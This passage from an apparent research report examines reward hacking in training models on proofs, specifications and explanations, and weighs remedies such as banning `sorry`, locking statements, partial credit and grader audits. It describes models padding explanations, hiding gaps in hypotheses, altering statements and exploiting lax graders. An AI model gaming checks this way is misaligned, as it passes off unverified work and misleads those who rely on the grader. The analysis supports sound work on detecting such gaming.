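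The five extra features were true of the request, and the model cited them openly. Its explanation still accounts for the decision the user asked about, although it obscures which facts mattered. An added hypothesis, by contrast, may be false in the user's case, and then the result doesn't apply. Padding shows that training can lead a model to exploit a reward that never falls when it adds something, but not how often models will add false or hidden conditions.

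Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison in a second software framework, with ten runs that varied the model and the training settings. The model trained on sufficiency ended below the one trained on the exact reward in all ten runs, and clearly so in seven. The padding also recurred, but the damage was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including the model's numerical precision and the number of weights they trained, but none accounted for it. A formula that had closely matched the damage in the first set of runs gave values that were much too high in the second.

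The results also did not carry over fully to real policies. When the researchers trained on nine public policies and tested on five others, the tasks were so easy that the model learned nothing from most training steps, and no reward caused detectable damage. Models trained on the exact reward with invented policies showed no significant gain on real ones. The padding did carry over, and the padded explanations had the highest average score on the real policies by the exact formula, because citing nearly everything reduced precision only slightly there.

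### What each remedy costs

Banning `assume`, `sorry` and similar constructs is the easiest remedy, because a short script can find them. For these constructs, a ban raises d almost to 1. But programmers also use them to mark gaps honestly. If an `assume` with a comment beside it earns zero reward, as it does in SpecRL, a model can't get credit for a proof that is complete except for one marked line. The ban then lowers h as well as raising d. In Ilin's project, an agent that had come to treat `sorry` as something to eliminate moved its gaps into the hypotheses, where a search for forbidden words doesn't find them. A ban also misses ordinary conditions such as `requires x >= 0`.

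Locking the statement catches those. Tan's comparison of clauses does for Dafny roughly what Comparator does for Lean. But someone has to write the statement correctly first, because locking it also preserves any errors in it, as the cowbell problem shows. Locking also stops a model from adding a condition that the task needs, unless there is a separate way to report the problem. It doesn't help when the task is to write the specification, as in SpecRL.

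Giving credit for honest partial results raises h, which makes honesty more attractive without better detection or a larger penalty. AIProver's reward scale, described earlier, gives 0.50 for the right statement with an unfinished proof and 0.30 for a complete proof of the wrong one. A changed statement that escapes notice earns at least 0.90. On those figures, changing the statement still pays unless the comparison catches it about two times in three:

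0.90(1 − d) + 0.30d > 0.50 whenever d < 0.67.

Partial credit also has a drawback, because models learn to seek it. In Tan's first run, the 0.1 reward for code that compiled pushed the model towards templates that compiled but proved nothing. If h is too high, a model may stop attempting the hard part. Partial credit also can't replace detection, because the grader still has to confirm that a partial answer lists all its gaps. Nor does partial credit address assumptions that the model made without noticing.

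Developers can also audit the grader before they train against it. For *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated many kinds of wrong answers and measured the fraction a grader accepted, which estimates 1 − d. A deliberately careless arithmetic grader accepted 83% of the wrong answers, so d was about 0.17. With h = 0.2, the penalty would have to exceed 3.8 to remove the incentive to hide assumptions. When a simple search program optimized answers against the careless grader, their average reward reached 0.97, but a stricter grader accepted only 15% of them.

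The audit also shows which repair to make first. A lax grader for code accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the function to return the right value instead of just printing it cut that to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. An auditor could test a grader for added assumptions the same way, by taking correct proofs, adding an unneeded restriction to each statement, and counting how many the grader still accepts.

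This takes little computing time, since Ray needed no specialized hardware. The greater difficulty is that somebody must know which answers are wrong. Stricter graders may also reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats. In a test of two existing tools for checking mathematical answers, one accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers and could read 90 of the 100 answers. The other accepted no wrong answers but could read only 76. Neither rejected a correct answer in that small sample.

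Checking how a reward ranks answers can reveal more than counting the answers it accepts. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each reward preferred the worse of two explanations. The sufficiency reward did so 21% of the time and tended to score explanations too high, which correctly predicted padding. The reward for the right decision alone did no better than chance. In training, it soon gave every attempt full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The audit predicted the kind of failure but not its severity. It also required the exact reward for comparison, which someone grading a long proof or a code repair usually doesn't have. Without that, the audit covers only the wrong answers someone thought to include, so it misses assumptions nobody anticipated.
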